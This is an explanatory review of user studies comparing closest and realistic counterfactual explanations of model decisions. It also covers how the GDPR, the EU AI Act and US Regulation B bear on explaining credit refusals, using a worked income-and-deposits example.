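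In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) describe the first user study to compare closest and realistic counterfactuals directly, a game about feeding aliens. They expected realistic counterfactuals to help people learn, but found the opposite. A bias against realism is unlikely to explain this result, since Artelt and Hammer had proposed a density threshold for counterfactuals two years earlier.

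### How the game works

The player looks after a pack of ten aliens for 12 rounds. Each round, they choose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed the pack, up to six per plant. A good mixture makes the pack grow and a bad one makes it shrink, but nobody tells the player which plants matter. After every second round, the player sees their last two choices together with counterfactuals, which are mixtures that would have given a better result.

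Under the hidden rule, growth rises with the amount of plant 2, but only if the mixture also contains one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 have no effect. Kuhl and colleagues generated data from this rule and trained a decision tree on it, with at most four levels of splits. The tree's prediction for each mixture determined how the pack grew.

One group of players received closest counterfactuals, the smallest changes to their own mixtures that would have improved the result. The other group received counterfactuals that had to be mixtures from the training data, a restriction that FACE also uses. Kuhl and colleagues call these "computationally plausible".

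The Alien Zoo uses an invented world because people's existing knowledge affects how they use an explanation, and no player has experience feeding aliens. A companion paper, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, reports that players who received counterfactuals did better than players who received no explanation. That experiment used only closest counterfactuals, so there is no such comparison for realistic ones.

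For the main comparison, they recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They excluded 26 for signs of carelessness, such as playing too fast or failing attention checks, which left 40 players in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

### What the players learned

The closest group pulled ahead late in the game, with packs larger by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 (p = .012) and 1.10 in round 12 (p < .001). The difference between the groups changed significantly over the rounds (p = .017), but it was not significant when averaged over the whole game (p = .112).

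An effect of 1.10 standard deviations is large, but pack size exaggerates differences in skill because growth compounds. A pack growing by 20% each round goes from 10 aliens to 89 in 12 rounds, while one growing by 10% reaches 31. The late gap may therefore come from slightly better choices throughout the game rather than from a sudden improvement near the end.

After the game, the players said which plants they thought were relevant and which they thought were irrelevant, and rated the feedback. Guessing would produce 2.5 correct answers out of five, on average, on each question about the plants.

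| Measure | Closest group | Plausible group | p value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about relevant plants, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 | .255 |
| Correct answers about irrelevant plants, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 | .643 |
| Rating: the feedback helped (higher is better) | 3.70 | 3.64 | .968 |
| Rating: I could make use of the feedback | 3.78 | 3.61 | .513 |
| Rating: the feedback would help others | 3.75 | 3.65 | .631 |

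The plausible group did significantly better than chance at naming the relevant plants (p = .005), while the closest group, with a score of 2.85, did not (p = .331). But the difference between the groups was not significant, so this is not good evidence that realistic counterfactuals teach people more than the closest ones about which features matter.

It is still surprising that the closest group did no better on this question. If the tree learned the rule, a closest counterfactual never changes plants 1 and 3, because that would only add distance. A mixture from the training data will usually differ from the player's in those plants too. So the closest group had clearer evidence about which plants mattered, and apparently used it to feed the aliens better but could not say what they had learned. Some may have just copied the suggested mixtures.

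Kuhl and colleagues excluded 16 of 50 players from the plausible group and 10 of 50 from the closest group, which adds some uncertainty to the results. They had set the exclusion rules in advance, and the imbalance could be chance. However, one rule excluded players who kept choosing the same mixture without improving, and the kind of explanation players received could have affected that behaviour.

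### Similar or probable

Kuhl and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two things people may mean by "plausible". One is probability, which a density constraint roughly measures, and the other is similarity to what actually happened. The philosopher David Lewis held that a counterfactual statement is about a world that differs as little as possible from our own. Later experiments found that people judge an imagined event more plausible the more it resembles the real one.

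The players knew nothing about what aliens eat, so no mixture could seem more probable to them than another. They could only judge a suggestion by how far it was from their own choice, which may have made the closest counterfactuals seem more plausible. Kuhl and colleagues also suggest that a near miss may motivate people to improve, and that larger differences may take more mental effort to process.

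The researchers did not ask the players how plausible the counterfactuals seemed, so the experiment does not test this explanation. How they built the data suggests a simpler one. They first generated all 32,768 possible mixtures equally often, then drew a sample of 10,922 cases so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. At least two thirds of the mixtures were therefore missing from the training data, but apparently only because the sample had left them out, so they were no stranger than the mixtures that remained.

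A density constraint would have been pointless in the full alien data, where every mixture was equally common. Restricting the counterfactuals to training cases therefore made them more distant without making them more realistic. In a credit dataset, by contrast, many combinations are missing because the features depend on each other, as income and deposits do. The experiment is good evidence that needlessly large changes make it harder for novices to learn, but weak evidence about realism.

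Kuhl and colleagues also acknowledge that, unlike in real decisions, players could change any plant they liked, and changing one never affected another. They note that the interaction effect was small and needs confirmation in larger studies.

### When people know the subject

People do have expectations about their own shopping, and a realistic counterfactual could match them. In *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to judge explanations of card offers based on their own purchases. Each explanation named a few shops and implied that the offer would have ranked lower if the customer had not bought anything there. Some versions of the method also used a statistical model to estimate how likely the altered purchase history was.

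Respondents found one version without the likelihood model more sensible than two versions with it (p = .009 and .006). In another pair of versions, the likelihood model made no significant difference. The favoured version listed the fewest shops, 3.0 on average compared with 3.4 and 3.5, and respondents said they preferred short lists. They also rated it above another version without the likelihood model, which listed 4.0 shops (p = .022). Brevity may therefore explain the preference better than realism does.

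Other people want more detail. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of counterfactuals about credit, income or lung cancer and asked which was more satisfying. The counterfactuals came from DiCE, which looks for several small changes, from FACE, or from the researchers' own method, which falls between the two. The researchers expected people to like FACE best because it returns only real cases.

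People did not prefer any one method overall. The only significant preference was for DiCE over FACE on the lung cancer data (p = .014), and with nine comparisons, chance alone would produce a p value that low about one time in eight. Williams and colleagues nevertheless report a preference for distant counterfactuals, based on the reasons people wrote down. In the credit comparisons, people gave more detail as their main reason for 28 of 430 choices and fewer changes for only 2. For income, the figures were at least 40 and 8 out of 573. This suggests that some people see a longer list of changes as a fuller plan. But people gave this reason for fewer than one in ten choices, and a longer list is not necessarily more realistic.

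The written reasons show more about how people judge realism. One participant objected to a FACE profile because a job in tech support doesn't require a doctorate. Another called a FACE profile wrong because the person had yellow fingers but did not smoke. Both profiles came from the data, so a density constraint or a search among training cases could have produced them, yet they conflicted with the participants' ideas about which traits go together. Other participants ignored probability and considered how bad a change would be for them. One wrote, "i take yellow fingers over anxiety any day."

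### Realistic for whom

Loan applicants also seem to judge a counterfactual more by the change they would have to make than by the profile they would end up with. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, interviewed 41 people twice about imaginary credit refusals. In the first interview, each participant chose between pairs of counterfactuals in 25 scenarios. Choudhury and colleagues used the choices to estimate how hard each participant found it to change five features, such as income or education, and gave each feature a weight for that person.

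In the second interview, each participant chose between a counterfactual that was closer by the ordinary measure and one that was closer by their personal weights. They picked the personally weighted one 80.2% of the time. In an earlier pilot study with 20 other people, weights chosen by the researchers matched only 36% of choices. The order of difficulty varied a lot from person to person.

Participants also rejected a change altogether if it exceeded certain limits. One said they could not realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. A density constraint would not rule out such a change, since many applicants earn 20% more than this participant.

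The study does not test realism in the statistical sense. Choudhury and colleagues invented the applicants and drew each feature independently, so a counterfactual had no correlations to violate. They also removed suggestions they found counterintuitive, such as lowering one's income. The 80.2% therefore supports closest counterfactuals over realistic ones only indirectly, by showing that people care about distance when it is measured by their own effort.

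Ratings of other counterfactuals also suggest that people value changes they could make. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors of overall satisfaction were whether the changes seemed feasible and whether people believed they would work. Since the same people gave all the ratings, a good general impression of a counterfactual may have raised all its scores. Domnich and colleagues also cite a study by Förster and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with coherent counterfactuals, meaning ones whose parts fit together.

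### Computed and perceived plausibility

The most direct evidence on whether measures of realism agree with human judgement comes from *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, March 2026). In this study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals from three datasets, about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. About 24 people rated each counterfactual on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

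The researchers measured closeness to the data as the average distance to the five nearest training cases. Over all 85 counterfactuals, the correlation between this distance and the average of the five ratings was below 0.1 in absolute value. Plausibility is one of the five ratings, and a single factor explained 74% of the variation in them, so plausibility alone is unlikely to behave very differently. For heart disease, they report the result for each rating separately, and closeness did not correlate significantly with any of them, including plausibility.

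The exception was the mushroom data, where closeness was among several measures that correlated with ratings of satisfaction and sufficient detail, at between −0.38 and −0.64. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to mushrooms. But participants answered on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), so the correlations would mean the opposite unless the researchers reversed the scale for the analysis.

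Among seven measures, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating across all three datasets (0.31, p = .004). This score compares a counterfactual's distance from its new class with its distance from the nearest other class. It is closer to the usual meaning of plausibility than the study's measure of closeness, which counts neighbours from any class. If higher numbers meant better ratings in the analysis, people slightly preferred counterfactuals that clearly belonged to the desired class.

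However, all 85 counterfactuals came from a single method that steers the search towards a typical example of the desired class. Participants may therefore have seen few clearly unrealistic counterfactuals, and a measure of realism can hardly predict ratings if realism barely varies. The study was also too small to rule out a modest relationship, because a measured correlation of 0.1 across 85 counterfactuals is compatible with a true one of about 0.3. The study shows that closeness to the data is a poor guide to which of several fairly realistic counterfactuals people will like. People may still object to a very unrealistic one, as a participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues did to a suggestion of working 99 hours a week.

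### Learning, liking and acting

People do not always like the explanations that teach them most. The two groups in the Alien Zoo rated their feedback almost equally, although one played better. Domnich and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which learning and liking also differed. Van der Waa and colleagues found that counterfactuals increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions of what the system would do. Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the system but did not reliably increase their trust in it.

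None of these studies observed people acting on an explanation outside a game. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) came closer in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, which examines whether people accept and would act on the advice that requires the smallest change. According to Choudhury and colleagues, the 362 participants' willingness to accept advice did not depend on the size of the change. But people who say they would follow advice may not do so, especially if it takes a year. Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) write in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* that nobody had yet seriously tested the usual measures of effort from both a computational and a human perspective.

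The user studies therefore weaken the argument that counterfactuals should be constrained to the manifold because people need realistic ones to understand or accept an explanation. They have little bearing on the argument that unrealistic advice fails when people follow it, because that failure comes after the survey is over, and an applicant who was satisfied with the advice when surveyed may still be refused again after following it.

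A better experiment would separate realism from distance. In the income-and-deposits example, the most probable approved profile, (0.97, 0.94), has a counterpart at (−0.17, −1.34), on the other side of the closest counterfactual. Both profiles score exactly 1, change two features, and are 1.35 away from the average applicant. But in the second, the gap between income and deposits is more than eight standard deviations, which no real applicant would have. If people learned more from the first profile, distance could not explain the difference. The researchers would still have to tell participants how income and deposits normally go together, or choose features whose relationship participants already know.

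## A credit refusal in law: which explanation is owed

When a bank chooses how to explain a credit refusal, it has to consider what the law requires as well as how well applicants understand the explanation and how useful it is as advice. A realistic counterfactual alone may not be enough if the law requires an account of how the model reached its decision, but the case for the manifold constraint is stronger if the law requires usable advice. The main legal texts in the European Union and the United States mostly concern the decision already made. None of them mentions a data manifold or requires an altered profile to be realistic, so applying them to this dispute takes some inference.

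### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet gave no further explanation, and the dispute over enforcing the court's decision reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

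A court-appointed expert thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held instead that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The CJEU added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result".

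That nearly describes a counterfactual explanation, but the CJEU offered it as one possibility and left the decision to the Austrian court. It did not specify whether the variation should be the smallest possible, realistic, or limited to one entry at a time.

According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the right to this information is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. The court does not discuss advice for a future application in its judgment.

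In the income-and-deposits example, the bank refuses the average applicant because 2·x1 − x2 is below 1. The advice drawn from the most probable approved profile, "raise income and deposits", fits the wording about a variation in the data, since the bank would have approved that profile. But it implies that larger deposits help, when the bank penalises them. An applicant might well want to contest that penalty, so a court that takes the words "actually applied" seriously should probably find this explanation insufficient on its own. The advice drawn from the closest counterfactual, "raise income and lower deposits", gets both directions right.

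Two separate statements would be clearer still: the bank would have approved the applicant if their income had been 0.50 higher, and it would also have approved them if their deposits had been 1.00 lower. Both profiles are far off the data manifold, but that does not matter to someone who only wants to contest the rule.

The two statements also reveal this simple model's entire decision rule, because two points determine a line. A bank might therefore object that the statements disclose a trade secret, and might prefer a realistic counterfactual because it discloses less. Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that claims a trade secret cannot make that choice itself. It has to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case.

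### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* contains a separate right to an explanation. A person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the systems in Annex III, a list that includes credit scoring according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, a vendor's guide. Like the CJEU's ruling, Article 86 concerns a decision already made, and it does not mention advice.

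The date from which the right applies is less clear. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. Article 86 seems to apply already, because the amendments did not change it. However, they did postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk before the new date. The amendments also exempt systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An applicant refused in December 2026 therefore probably has a stronger claim under the GDPR, which the AI Act does not affect.

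### Principal reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require American lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. In *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official commentary on the regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to describe "the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that relies on a credit scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal one. It must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

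A lender therefore can't replace an odd reason with a more sensible one. If the bank's model did not score deposits, the bank could not name them as a reason, even though a realistic counterfactual or conditional Shapley values could suggest that they mattered. This requirement works much like the Dummy axiom of Sundararajan and Najmi.

The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with an average score for that factor, and names the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below that average. The average can cover all applicants, or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Lenders can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

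In a linear model, the applicant's score on factor i is β_i · x_i, and the average over all applicants is β_i · μ_i. The shortfall is

β_i · μ_i − β_i · x_i = −β_i · (x_i − μ_i)

which is the interventional Shapley value with its sign reversed. The commentary does not mention Shapley values, so the resemblance is an inference from the arithmetic.

The other method replaces μ_i with the average for people who only just pass. In the income-and-deposits example, this average is the most probable approved profile, (0.97, 0.94), which scores 1.94 for income and −0.94 for deposits. American law therefore allows a realistic profile as a benchmark, but the lender measures the applicant's distance from it in the model's points, so the negative weight on deposits still affects the comparison.

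The table shows both methods applied to three refused applicants. Only people who score exactly 1 count as just approved. A positive number means the applicant falls below the average on that factor, so the factor is a possible reason for the refusal.

| Applicant (income, deposits) | Total score | Income, compared with all | Deposits, compared with all | Income, compared with just approved | Deposits, compared with just approved |
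|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.94 | −0.94 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3.94 | −1.94 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.14 | −0.34 |

Comparing the average applicant with all applicants produces no reason for refusal, but comparing them with people who only just pass produces one, income. "Raise income and deposits" would therefore poorly describe what counted against this applicant, who lost fewer points for deposits than people who just qualified. "Raise income and lower deposits" describes the model correctly, but neither method makes deposits a principal reason. The best notice lists only income. The matching counterfactual raises income by 0.50 and leaves deposits unchanged, which takes the applicant off the manifold.

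The applicant at (−1, −1) also gets "income" from both methods, whereas conditional Shapley values would blame both features almost equally.

The third applicant's deposits are slightly, but not unusually, high for their income. Yet the only reason for refusal is deposits if the bank compares them with all applicants, and income if it compares them with applicants who barely passed. The CFPB accepts both methods, so the bank can choose which reason to give.

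Both methods also need a separate score for each factor, which a random forest or a neural network does not provide. A lender with such a model must first choose an attribution method, and the commentary does not discuss how to choose one. The rule about factors actually scored favours interventional values.

### Features and actions

The notices provide little advice. The CFPB does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. It can likewise list "deposits" whether the applicant would need to raise or lower them. The third applicant might receive only that word, assume that their deposits were too small, and move savings into the account, which would lower their score.

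In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) criticise both kinds of explanation for assuming that a change in a feature corresponds clearly to a real-world action. "Raise income" could mean working overtime, changing jobs or declaring previously omitted earnings, and each could affect deposits differently. A manifold constraint does not solve this problem, because even a realistic profile lists feature values without specifying how to reach them.

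They also question whether the training data's distribution is enough to put different features on a common scale. The income-and-deposits example relies on that distribution by measuring both features in standard deviations, although income is usually much harder to change than deposits.

### Withdrawn and amended rules

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty applies to algorithms. In the first, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders to give specific reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. In the second, from 2023, it told lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

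The withdrawal did not remove the duty, which comes from the Act and the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, says in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once without questioning their content. The law firm Covington criticised the second circular in *CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023), but noted that an appendix to Regulation B had for decades contained the basic rule that a lender may not just tick the closest reason on the form if that is not the reason it used.

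The second circular contains some support for usable advice, since the CFPB described the notices as an educational tool that helps people improve their credit status or correct lenders' mistakes. But it treated this as a benefit of giving accurate reasons, not as a separate duty to recommend achievable changes.

In April 2026, the agency also amended the regulation itself. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, which challenge neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Its other main changes concern special credit programmes and the discouragement of applicants. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The commentary on reasons for refusal was still in place in August.

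The change does affect what applicants can do with an explanation. Frye and colleagues favour on-manifold attributions partly because they can reveal that a model depends on sex through other entries in the file. Under the new rule, that finding is less useful to an applicant bringing a claim under the Act, unless it helps show that the lender intended to discriminate.

State law may give applicants more. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes. Suppose a bank's file puts an applicant at (0.9, 1.1), with a score of 0.7, but the bank has counted a transfer twice and the true figure for deposits is 0.8. Correcting that entry raises the score to 1.0, enough for the loan. To see that the mistake mattered, the applicant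 needs to know how the score changes when deposits change and income stays the same. Wachter and colleagues gave this reason in 2017 for treating the features as independent.
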